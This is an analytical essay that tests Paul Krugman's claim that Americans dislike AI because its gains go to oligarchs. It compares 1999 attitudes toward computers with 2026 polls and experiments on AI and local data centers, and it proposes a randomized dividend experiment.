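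Pew Research Center's *Optimism Reigns, Technology Plays Key Role* (1999) reports that 69 percent thought the gap between rich and poor would widen over the next 50 years, and 52 percent thought the global economy would hurt the average American. In the same survey, 81 percent were optimistic about their own and their families' future. In Winner's figures, 46 percent said that unequal access to computing had widened gaps in income and opportunity.

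Americans expected computers to increase inequality, but evidently that wasn't enough to turn them against the technology. This counts against Krugman's idea that people dislike AI because its gains go to oligarchs. However, as Winner noted at the time, pollsters hadn't asked about technology companies' growing economic and political power, even though Bill Gates and the antitrust suit against Microsoft were well known. Americans may have resented Gates in 1999 in much the way Krugman thinks they resent AI's owners now, but if they did, they still thought well of computers.

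### Jobs, pay and shares

People were least worried about work. According to Winner, 87 percent weren't concerned that computers might eliminate their jobs, and 40 percent thought computers in the workplace would raise wages. He called the lack of concern "bizarre", because computers had already replaced many telephone operators and bank clerks.

In 1999, employers were adding more than 250,000 jobs a month, so someone who lost a job to a computer could expect to find another. *The Employment Situation* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) reports an average gain of 67,000 jobs a month over the year to October 2026, in a much larger workforce, followed by a loss of 6,000 in November.

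The unemployment rate does not show this difference. It was 4.0 percent in November 2026, slightly below its average for 1999. But it had fallen from 4.5 percent a year earlier even though about 120,000 fewer people had jobs. The rate fell because the labor force, meaning people working or looking for work, shrank by a million. Retirement and deportations could both have contributed, and neither makes it easier to feel secure in a job.

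In the second half of the 1990s, wages also rose faster than prices for low-paid, middle-paid and high-paid workers, after a long period in which the lowest-paid had mostly lost ground. By contrast, average hourly earnings rose 3.0 percent in the year to November 2026, and Rugaber (2026) reports in *US consumer confidence soars with elections in the rearview mirror* that prices were rising faster than the average weekly paycheck.

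These gains probably did more to improve the public mood in 1999 than computers did. When the Pew Research Center asked people who thought they lived better than their families had in the 1950s why, 40 percent mentioned jobs or the economy and 13 percent mentioned technology. Optimism was also common among people with low incomes. Pew found it among 73 percent of those earning less than $20,000 a year, compared with 90 percent of those earning more than $75,000.

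Share ownership is the one comparison that favors the present. According to the Federal Reserve's survey of household finances, the proportion of families that owned stock, including through retirement accounts, rose from about a third in 1989 to about half in 1998 and was 58 percent in 2022. More families can therefore gain from a rising market now than in the dot-com years. But in the 1990s millions of people were investing in the market for the first time, and they liked it. Sixty-nine percent of Pew's respondents called mutual funds a change for the better and only 3 percent a change for the worse, a better result than the internet got.

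### Krugman's three reasons

By October 2025, business spending on information technology had already matched its 1999 peak as a share of the economy. That month, Krugman blamed the lack of 1990s-style cheerfulness on weak hiring, fear of AI and politics.

Krugman's evidence on the labor market included the low quit rate, which is the share of workers who voluntarily leave their jobs each month. People quit less when they doubt they can find another job. Because the official figures on hiring and quitting don't go back to 1999, he relied on the survey question about whether jobs were plentiful. A year later, weak hiring was still his best-supported reason, because employers were adding so few jobs.

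He added that people in the 1990s should have been worried about the internet, because social media went on to do immense social and psychological damage. He remembers that few people were worried at the time, and the finding that 87 percent weren't concerned about their jobs supports this. There is no equally good modern figure to compare it with, because pollsters now tend to ask what AI will do to jobs in general, and people are often gloomier about the country than about themselves. In 1999, for example, Pew Research Center's *Technology Triumphs, Morality Falters* found that 63 percent thought their own lives were better than their families' had been in the 1950s, but only 44 percent thought life in the United States had improved.

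On politics, Krugman pointed out that 78 percent of Americans approved of Bill Clinton's handling of the economy in March 1999, more than twice Trump's figure. The Conference Board's index of consumer confidence jumped from 91.9 in October 2026 to 103.3 in November, the month of the midterms. Econbrowser's *November Confidence Boost Interpreted* (2026) attributes the rise to Democrats and independents, presumably cheered by the election results. Republicans became slightly less confident. Gasoline had also fallen from $4.30 to $3.61 a gallon in a month, but that should have pleased Republicans too. All three groups were living in the same economy, so Krugman was very likely right that politics matters.

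Even after the jump, confidence was far below its level at the end of the 1990s boom. The Conference Board's index passed 140 in 2000, and the University of Michigan's, which uses a different scale, reached 112 that January. The Michigan index was 46.3 in Surveys of Consumers' *Preliminary Results for October 2026* (2026), with steep drops among people with lower incomes or smaller stock portfolios, and had risen to 55.7 by early December. Reuters' *US consumer sentiment improves further in early December* (2026) quotes the survey's director, Joanne Hsu, on people's continued dissatisfaction with the cost of living.

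The Michigan figures overstate the decline because the university has moved from telephone interviews to online ones, which produce gloomier answers. Econbrowser's *Preliminary UMich Sentiment Upside Surprise* (2026) corrects for this and still finds sentiment fairly low.

All three reasons concern the general mood, not people's opinion of AI. Much of the optimism of 1999 had gone long before ChatGPT. When Pew repeated its question about the future in April 2010, after the financial crisis, 64 percent were optimistic about their own and their families' lives, down from 81 percent, according to MarketingCharts' *Americans Have General Optimism about Future* (2010). Gloom may make people readier to think badly of a new technology, but the same public still likes computers and the internet, so gloom can explain only part of the hostility to AI.

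### Financial news in the bars

In *bubbel trubbel*, a conversation with Jared Bernstein and Jason Furman published on November 14, Krugman (2026) recalled that bars in the late 1990s showed the financial news channel CNBC instead of sports. The housing bubble of the 2000s had television shows about renovating houses and reselling them at a profit. He doesn't see the same popular obsession with investing in AI. Established companies are doing most of the spending, and he joked that the boom might be a midlife crisis among technology billionaires trying to repeat their former glory.

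He cited the lack of popular enthusiasm as a reason to doubt that AI is a bubble. That point also bears on why people feel shut out. The Star's article makes a similar point, that the dot-com boom gave people at least the illusion that they could take part. Amazon sold shares to the public in 1997, three years after Jeff Bezos founded it. OpenAI was worth hundreds of billions of dollars while it was still privately held, so most of the gain in its value went to insiders and large investors.

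But ordinary people can invest in the boom, since anyone with a brokerage account could buy shares in Nvidia. William Quinn, a historian of financial bubbles quoted in The Star, thinks modern markets make it easy for them to speculate. Lack of access therefore only partly explains any lack of excitement. Quinn says he can't remember another boom that met "such active hostility".

Krugman also said in that conversation that the internet turned out to be a very big technology, but that the companies that spent the most on it "didn't capture much of the gains". Furman saw signs that AI could go the same way, because users can switch chatbots so easily. If it does, the hyperscalers' shareholders will have paid for a technology that mostly benefits everyone else. That outcome would contradict the "for" in "of, by and for oligarchs", so Krugman's remark fits poorly with his column.

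### The fax machine

Noah Smith opens his reply to Krugman with a famous mistake Krugman made in 1998, when he predicted that the internet's growth would slow drastically because most people have nothing to say to each other. Krugman wrote that by 2005 or so it would be clear that the internet's effect on the economy had been "no greater than the fax machine's". The prediction appeared in Red Herring, a magazine about the technology business, according to Wreflection's *AI’s Dial-Up Era*.

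Smith objects that the internet did much more than let people talk. Companies used it to manage supply chains and find customers and workers, and households gained a lot from online shopping and good home connections. He adds that a productivity boom driven by information technology was already under way when Krugman wrote. This is the most damaging detail, because it means Krugman overlooked a change already happening as well as failing to foresee the future. Krugman could be making the same mistake about AI if its benefits are appearing where he isn't looking.

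Krugman's 1998 prediction is much weaker evidence against the rest of his argument. He was wrong then about how much the internet would matter, but in 2026 he accepts that AI may matter enormously and argues about who gains from it and how many people it employs. Other people can check those claims against data on payrolls, imports and share ownership, without relying on his record as a forecaster.

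Smith also notes that Krugman argued in 2023 that the internet's economic impact had been disappointing. Krugman may therefore still think he was partly right, and Smith concedes that whether he was depends on what one expected.

The 1998 prediction makes Krugman a more credible witness to the mood of the time, because he didn't share the enthusiasm for the internet and so is unlikely to be confusing his own excitement with everyone else's. Others had doubts too. NBC News' *American attitudes about AI today mirror poll answers* cites a 1999 CBS News poll in which 48 percent thought it wasn't all that important for school-age children to be able to use the internet.

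### Warnings and trust

The people who built the internet mostly promised that it would make life better. Weber (2026) edited The Industry Standard, a San Francisco magazine that covered the dot-com boom. In *‘Change the World’ idealism is dying in Silicon Valley*, he remembers an idealistic belief that the internet would empower people, though he and his colleagues knew they were in a bubble. The leaders of AI companies promise a great deal too, but they also warn about lost jobs and human extinction. Bill Gates replied "Not for most things" when the talk-show host Jimmy Fallon asked him whether we would still need humans.

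At least one prominent technologist did give a warning during the earlier boom. In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, wrote in Wired magazine that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could endanger the human species. But he was writing about technologies that barely existed, so his readers could keep using email without worry. When the head of an AI company gives a warning, it is about the product the company sells.

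The difference in warnings fits the polls better than a difference in benefits does. It would explain why so many more people feel harmed by AI than felt harmed by the internet, including people who have lost nothing yet. But the warnings are only one of several things that changed. A warning that AI will take half of all entry-level office jobs is likely to frighten workers more when few employers are hiring.

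Trust in government has also fallen. About a third of Americans in 1999 told pollsters that they trusted the government in Washington to do what is right at least most of the time, and by September 2025 only 17 percent did. People who distrust the government have less reason to believe that it will control a dangerous technology or share out the gains. But even in 1999, 52 percent of Pew's respondents expected political leaders to become less honest. And in 1994, when the web was just starting to spread, trust in the government was about as low as it is now, yet the internet became popular within five years.

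## Why people dislike AI: stated reasons, comparisons and experiments

Krugman argues that people dislike AI because so little of the gain reaches them, but he doesn't show this. If he is right, people who benefit more from AI should like it more, people who dislike it should mention the lack of benefits when they explain why, and offering them a share of the gains should make them less hostile. Some of this would also be true if people disliked AI out of fear, since a worker who is afraid of being replaced would also welcome a share of the profits.

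### The reasons people give

Job loss is at or near the top of people's stated concerns about AI. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 71 percent of adults in June expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024, while 5 percent expected it to lead to more jobs. In Change Research's *Americans Feel AI’s Impact and Worry About the Future*, which reports answers in people's own words, Republicans, Democrats and independents all raised job loss as a top concern. The second theme was misinformation, including deepfakes. One woman expected AI to make the wealthy wealthier "while the bottom half sinks lower", which is close to Krugman's complaint.

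Blue Rose Research (2026), the firm of the Democratic pollster David Shor, found that 56 percent of voters worried that they or a relative would lose a job to AI within a year, but only 52 percent worried about losing a job within a year for any reason. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, because losing a job for any reason includes losing one to AI. Some people were presumably reacting to the mention of AI rather than estimating the odds.

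A pollster can also suggest a reason that people wouldn't have thought of themselves. In Verasight's *AI leaves more Americans anxious than excited* (2026), 72 percent of 1,690 adults agreed that AI threatens human connection and authentic relationships. This is good evidence that the worry is common, but weaker evidence that it explains their dislike.

The complaint in Krugman's title is harder to find. Blue Rose came closest when it asked how much voters trust leaders in government and technology who say that AI will make the economy more productive in a way that benefits everyone. Thirty-six percent trusted the statement and 56 percent distrusted it. A majority therefore shares Krugman's view that the gains won't be widely spread, though some may have distrusted the leaders more than the claim. The Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily, quoted in IntelligentHQ's *The Violent AI Backlash*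 (2026), thinks many Americans doubt they will be among the winners because of their experience with technology over the last 20 years, so their disappointment may predate chatbots.

Expecting no benefit from AI is also different from expecting harm. A bookkeeper who thinks software will take her job expects harm, and Krugman attributes such dislike to fear rather than to a lack of benefits.

When people explain their opposition to data centers, they mostly talk about higher utility bills and environmental harm. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026) reports that 65 percent of 1,397 adults in a March Quinnipiac University poll opposed an AI data center in their community. The reasons included electricity costs (72 percent) and water use (64 percent). In Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026),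 59 percent of 1,000 people said they would think about higher energy or water prices, and 50 percent said environmental damage. Only 27 percent mentioned jobs, and about the same share mentioned tax revenue.

People cite jobs mainly as a reason to support a local data center. The University of Virginia's National Security Institute surveyed more than 3,200 adults for its *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026). Supporters of a local data center most often used the words "jobs", "community" and "future", while opponents most often used "water", "resources" and "environment". In a poll by the climate coalition America Is All In (2026), good local jobs were the most convincing reason to support a data center.

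Many Americans believed that data centers would bring jobs. In November 2025, Harvard government professor Stephen Ansolabehere had YouGov survey 1,000 Americans about large local projects. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) reports that nearly two-thirds said a data center would create long-term jobs. Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers’ impact in key areas* (2026), based on a January survey, reports that 25 percent thought data centers were mostly good for local jobs and 15 percent thought they were mostly bad.

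This is awkward for Krugman's argument, because people can't resent a shortage of jobs if they don't know about it. But the public was almost exactly neutral on data centers when Ansolabehere surveyed it, so belief in the jobs may have been limiting opposition. If his question about jobs got a much lower number today, it would suggest people turned against data centers partly because they stopped believing in the jobs.

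All of these surveys depend on people knowing why they hold an opinion, and people often don't. Ansolabehere tried to avoid this problem by measuring which beliefs went with support. People who thought a data center would lower electricity prices were 36 percentage points more likely to support one than people who thought it would raise them. Once he allowed for beliefs about jobs, growth, pollution and quality of life, that link was about half as strong. Expected quality of life was linked to support nearly three times as strongly as any other belief. But "quality of life" is broad, and someone who already dislikes data centers will probably say that one would make the town worse to live in, whatever their original reason.

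### Income, use and party

Comparing groups avoids having to ask people for their reasons. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in late February and early March, 26 percent viewed AI positively and 46 percent negatively, as Angelo (2026) reports in *People really hate AI but not as much as Iran—or Democrats*. The Greek Courier (2026), a blog, gives results by group for the same dates. The table shows the percentage with a positive view minus the percentage with a negative view.

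| Group | Net rating of AI |
|---|---|
| All voters | −20 |
| Upper-class voters | +2 |
| Men over 50 | +2 |
| Women aged 18 to 49 | −41 |
| Voters aged 18 to 34 | −44 |
| Republicans | 0 |
| Independents | −22 |
| Democrats | −36 |

The result for upper-class voters fits Krugman's argument, since the well-off own most of the shares that have risen in the boom. Fear of losing work explains it equally well, because the well-off are also safer if they lose a job. Both explanations could also apply to men over 50, who are more likely than young people to own shares, and many of whom have retired or soon will. A poll of 1,000 people can't include many upper-class voters, so their rating could easily be off by ten points or more.

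If Krugman is right, frequent users should like AI much more than people who never use it. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin (2026), in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, describe a University of Southern California survey of 2,980 adults in October. In that survey, 73 percent of daily users said the government was doing too little to regulate AI, compared with 76 percent of people who never used it. The share was highest, at 84 percent, among people who used it less than once a month. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found a slightly larger gap between users and nonusers on a similar question in its summer survey of 1,320 adults, where 63 percent of heavy users and 71 percent of nonusers wanted more regulation.

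People can want AI regulated without disliking it, but worry follows the same pattern. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 48 percent of daily users were worried about AI in August, compared with half of all Americans. These gaps probably overstate how much using AI improves people's opinion of it, because people who like AI are more likely to start and keep using it.

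Young people are the clearest exception to the idea that using AI leads people to like it. Change Research found that younger voters are more likely than older ones both to use AI and to fear its long-run effect on the economy. Gallup's surveys with Bentley University show that attitudes toward AI improved for two years and then cooled in 2026, especially among young adults (Gallup, 2026). Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that more Americans were using AI while their views of it soured.

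However, a claims adjuster whose employer makes her use a chatbot all day counts as a heavy user even if it only adds to her work. Half of users would give up AI for a month for about $11, so most people in these comparisons may gain too little from it to feel grateful. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could test Krugman's idea more fairly by adding a question about AI's effect on society to their survey and checking whether people who turn down $500 to give up AI answer it differently from people who would take $5. Self-selection would still be a problem, but the survey would at least measure benefits.

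Party differences are hard to explain by how much AI benefits people. In late 2024, Rutgers found that 56 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, it was 44 percent of Democrats and 56 percent of Republicans. The benefits of AI can't have shifted from Democrats to Republicans in under two years. The obvious change in that time is that Trump returned to office and championed AI.

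These before-and-after polls help test Krugman's suggestion that Trump "taints" the technology. He may well have tainted it among Democrats, but he seems to have made it more respectable among Republicans, and overall confidence barely changed, at 46 percent. Trump may therefore explain which Americans distrust AI better than how many do. But the share of Americans who are angry about AI grew from 19 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent in August 2026, so confidence may be a poor guide to how strongly people feel.

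Partisanship has had less effect on votes about data centers. *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (2026) compares two Ohio towns that voted in November. In Trenton, where Trump won 77 percent of the two-party vote in 2024, 80 percent voted to restrict data centers. In Granville, where Kamala Harris won 65 percent, 82 percent did.

### Is the hostility peculiarly American?

Several of Krugman's explanations for why Americans dislike AI are specific to the United States. If people in other countries are just as hostile to it, those explanations can't fully explain the hostility.

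Noah Smith thinks Americans are unusually afraid of AI. In an essay that Asia Times republished as *I love AI and why you should too* (2025), he asks why they are so scared when Koreans, Indians, Israelis and Chinese people aren't, and says Europeans are much less frightened too. He wonders whether the cause is political unrest, social division, the entitlement that comes with wealth, or a lack of contact with physical industry.

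Smith is right about Asia, but opinion in Europe is more mixed. In the Pew Research Center's 2025 survey of 25 countries, about half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 16 percent in South Korea. An earlier international report, quoted in the online discussion *Why do Americans hate A.I.?*, put optimism about AI at 39 percent in the United States, 40 percent in Canada and 36 percent in the Netherlands.

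Americans are among the most worried people in the world about AI, but Italians and Australians are similarly worried, and they don't have Trump as president or economies built around American hyperscalers. South Koreans and Indians are both fairly relaxed about AI. South Korea makes memory chips, so its people share in the boom through jobs and exports, which would fit Krugman's argument, but India has no comparable industry. Countries also differ in how fast their economies are growing, how much their people trust the government, and how freely they answer pollsters, so a comparison of 25 countries can't establish why some are more worried than others.

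Americans may be more unusual in their dislike of data centers. The polling firm Public First found substantially less support for them in the United States than in other countries, according to *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that wants more data centers built.

### Data centers and warehouses

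Experiments can get closer to causes because researchers randomly assign what each person hears. In the one most relevant to Krugman, the University of Virginia's institute asked 809 adults how they would feel about a new facility within 10 miles of home. It randomly assigned each person a data center, a distribution warehouse, a nuclear power plant or a landfill. *The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers* (Cole, 2026) reports that people liked warehouses most and landfills least, and preferred nuclear plants to data centers.

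Data centers ranked last for expected local benefits, and people were more willing to accept a facility if they thought their town or city would benefit. This is probably the best evidence for Krugman's argument, and the results for warehouses strengthen it. Cole expected warehouses to remind people of Amazon, yet people thought warehouse builders the least opportunistic of the four and data center developers the most. If people welcome an Amazon warehouse because it brings jobs, distrust of Big Tech alone can't explain their hostility to data centers.

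The institute also asked people to write down what came to mind. A third of those who considered a warehouse mentioned jobs, all of them favorably. Only 15 percent of those who considered a data center mentioned jobs, and a fifth of those were skeptical. Each group had roughly 200 people, so at most about six complained that a data center wouldn't bring jobs. The lack of jobs seems to leave people with one fewer reason to put up with data centers, rather than making them hate data centers, which is roughly the charitable reading of Krugman's column.

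One finding fits Krugman's column less well. People expected data centers to benefit the country about as much as nuclear plants do, and to benefit the nation more than their state and their state more than their town. They are complaining that the gains go elsewhere, as in ordinary NIMBYism, not that they go only to oligarchs.

The random assignment shows that people judge data centers more harshly than warehouses, but not why, because the two differ in power use, noise, familiarity and many other ways besides jobs. Within the experiment, expected benefits are only correlated with acceptance, and people who dislike a facility for some other reason may also deny that it will help the town.

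In August, Public First asked 2,007 adults whether they wanted more data centers in America for various purposes. Support exceeded opposition by 18 points for data centers used for online banking, video streaming and photo storage, but trailed it by 2 points for those used to train AI models. Both kinds employ very few people, so jobs can't explain the 20-point difference. Perhaps people accept data centers for banking because they use online banking, which would support Krugman. But most of them also use AI, or know people who do, so fear or dislike of AI is at least as likely an explanation.

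### Offering money

Shor tested the effect of a benefit more directly in January. When he asked voters about new AI data centers in their community, 31 percent supported them and 44 percent opposed them. He then asked whether voters would support the data centers if property taxes fell by 10 percent as a result. Support rose to 59 percent and opposition fell to 18 percent.

Revolving Door Project's *Support for Data Centers in Shor Supply* (2026) objects that a cut that large is unrealistic. Shor had pointed to Loudoun County in Virginia, where the property tax rate fell by more than a third, but Loudoun has the largest concentration of data centers in the world. Its experience isn't encouraging for developers either. In 2025 a state district that covers part of the county elected John McAuliff, a Democrat who had campaigned against data centers, over the Republican incumbent. Democrats did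 well all over Virginia that year, so he might have won anyway, but years of lower taxes evidently hadn't made data centers so popular that campaigning against them lost him the election.

In June the University of Virginia's institute asked people who didn't support a local data center what one-time tax rebate would change their mind. The median answer was $10,000, and 22 percent would accept only a payment above $1 million. Paying $10,000 to every resident of a median-sized county would cost $240 million, or about 3 percent of the price of Van Nieuwerburgh's typical $8.2 billion campus. If half the nonsupporters accepted it, support would rise from about 18 to 59 percent, coincidentally the same level Shor got with a tax cut.

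A cut of $300 a year would take more than 30 years to add up to $10,000, so the two polls give very different estimates of how much money it would take to win over a majority. Opposition grew between January and June, which may explain some of the difference, but the form of the question probably explains more. Although no money was at stake in either poll, people who can name any figure have reason to start high, as they would in a real negotiation, while people who hear a single offer can only accept or reject it.

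Money can also reduce support for data centers. In a POLITICO poll of 2,093 adults that January, support for a local data center halved if it would add $10 to monthly energy bills (Plautz and Marshall, 2026, *What do people know about data centers?*). At $25 a month, 48 percent of the people who had been open to a data center would oppose it. Ten dollars a month is $120 a year, roughly what data centers added to the cost of power for each person in the PJM region.

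These results support Krugman's assumption that people respond to what they get and what they pay. But people also respond to things that don't affect their finances. Climate Power (2026) found that people supported data centers by 25 points if clean energy powered them and opposed them by 16 points if fossil fuels did. And removing the main local drawbacks doesn't win most people over. *What's in It for Me?*, from the center-left think tank Third Way, cites the group's earlier poll on data centers that use no water and pass no electricity costs on to other customers. Only 43 percent wanted them in their state, and 41 percent were opposed. Some members of Third Way's focus group called them a "necessary evil".

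The Rainey Center, another policy group, told voters about the benefits a community might get, such as infrastructure, local jobs and community funds, and then asked whether they had become more supportive. The share who said they had become more supportive was 28 points larger than the share who said they had become less supportive. A statement that modern data centers recycle their water did slightly better, at 31 points. The design is weak because people who have just heard a favorable message can easily guess which answer the pollster wants. Comparing voters who heard the message with a random group who didn't would avoid that.

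The biggest problem with using any of these experiments to test Krugman's claim is that they measure support for data centers rather than attitudes toward AI. Someone might accept a data center in exchange for a tax cut and still hate AI.

### The industry's warnings

Krugman devotes as much space to fear of AI as he does to oligarchs, and many people share that fear. Noah Smith's *Roundup #88* (2026) describes a September Politico poll in which a bipartisan majority worried that AI could threaten human existence. Smith says he has hardly ever seen the two parties so united.

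It is less clear that this fear caused the hostility earlier in the year. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June, 27 percent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Anyone who really expected extinction should have ranked it above the price of groceries, so most of the 27 percent probably held the belief loosely or thought politicians could do nothing about it.

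The fear of losing a job is more immediate, and companies have encouraged it too. It explains better than the lack of benefits does why young people, who are just starting their careers, rate AI so badly even though they use it so much.

### Distrust of the companies

In the University of Southern California's survey, 71 percent of respondents said they did not trust big technology companies "at all" to do what is best for society when developing data centers, and 59 percent said the same of the national government. Even most Republicans and most daily AI users distrusted the companies.

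Several commentators, like Krugman, connect the dislike of AI to inequality. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* attributes a "techlash" to record income inequality, billionaires' closeness to politicians and the low taxes technology companies pay. In a New York Times essay quoted in New Savanna's *The populist backlash against A.I. is accelerating* (2026), David Wallace-Wells calls the largest AI labs the new faces of American oligarchy. He emphasizes control more than money, since five companies, each run by one person, would be shaping everyone's future.

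It matters for Krugman's argument whether people object mainly to the distribution of the gains or to a few executives having so much power, because a check in the mail would help only with the first. *How Sovereign Control, Decarbonization, and Energy Costs Shape Public Support*, a German study, suggests that control matters a good deal. It used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between invented projects whose features vary at random, so that researchers can measure the effect of each feature. Germans strongly preferred data centers run by German or European firms to ones run by American or Chinese firms, and the effect was large even compared with that of a substantial rise in electricity prices. An American version could vary whether the owner is a hyperscaler, a local utility or the town itself.

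Cole thinks distrust and missing benefits are connected, because people see developers who bring nothing to the community as opportunistic. That is plausible, but distrust could also make people expect few benefits, since residents who already think a developer is dishonest won't believe its promises about jobs.

### Trump, unwanted AI and the news

In POLITICO's poll, support for building data centers was also lower when the question mentioned Trump and AI. Among Harris voters, 49 percent favored building more data centers in the United States, but 28 percent favored a push by Trump to develop AI models by building them. Among people undecided about the midterms, support fell from 36 percent to 15 percent. Barry Rabe, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, thinks both labels have some negative associations, but that Trump's is particularly toxic to those two groups. The poll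 had no version that mentioned AI without Trump, which would have separated the two effects.

There is less evidence that people resent having AI forced on them, although Krugman listed this idea in June and Wallace-Wells describes AI as a product "foisted" on consumers. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reports that people think companies encourage AI use for a range of reasons, from making everyday tasks easier to replacing workers. Pollsters need to know whether people chose to use AI or had to. Sorting people by how often they use it groups enthusiasts with employees who had no choice, which could be one reason daily users are nearly as worried as everyone else.

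Some defenders of data centers blame the news for public hostility toward them. The Washington Examiner's *Panic! At the Data Center* attributes most of the animosity to misinformation and social panic, and notes that Northern Virginia has had data centers for decades. In POLITICO's poll, roughly a quarter of respondents either didn't know what a data center was or got its main function wrong.

Clark, Halsey and Alvarez (2026) write in *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans* that early reporting suggested worries about fresh water were driving local opposition to data centers, and that it may have exaggerated the problem. They surveyed 2,187 people in March, and more than 45 percent named electricity use as their main environmental concern, while only 27 percent named water use. Reporters may have brought data centers to people's attention without determining what people would dislike about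 them.

### How to test the claim

None of these experiments gives people a larger share of the gains from AI and then measures whether they like AI better. That is what Krugman's explanation needs, and it wouldn't be especially hard to do. Researchers could ask a few thousand adults what they think of AI and divide them at random into four groups for a year:

- **AI dividend.** They receive $50 a month, described truthfully as a share of AI companies' profits.
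- **Plain payment.** They receive $50 a month, with no mention of AI.
- **Free access.** They receive a subscription to one of the best AI services, with lessons in how to use it.
- **Comparison.** They receive nothing.

At the end, the researchers would repeat the original questions in a survey that didn't mention the payments. With about 1,600 people in each group, they would have a good chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points. An AI company would have to fund the dividend for the description to be true.

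If people who got the dividend came to like AI more than people who got the plain payment, Krugman would have good evidence that sharing the gains reduces hostility to AI. The plain payment controls for the possibility that money may improve people's mood about everything. If free access reduced hostility more than the dividend did, the problem would be that people haven't found AI useful, and the oligarchs would matter less as a cause.

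The researchers could compare this with the effect of fear by giving a random half of each group something to read about AI's dangers. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) offers a model. It surveyed people about AI before and after they read a briefing packet, and one of the packets consisted of articles about severe risks to society. An hour's reading is much less than people have absorbed from three years of headlines, so the experiment would probably understate the effect of fear. The test of the dividend would be more generous, because $50 a month is over four times what the median user thinks AI is worth. If that didn't improve people's opinion of AI, it would be hard to keep believing that they hate it because it does nothing for them.
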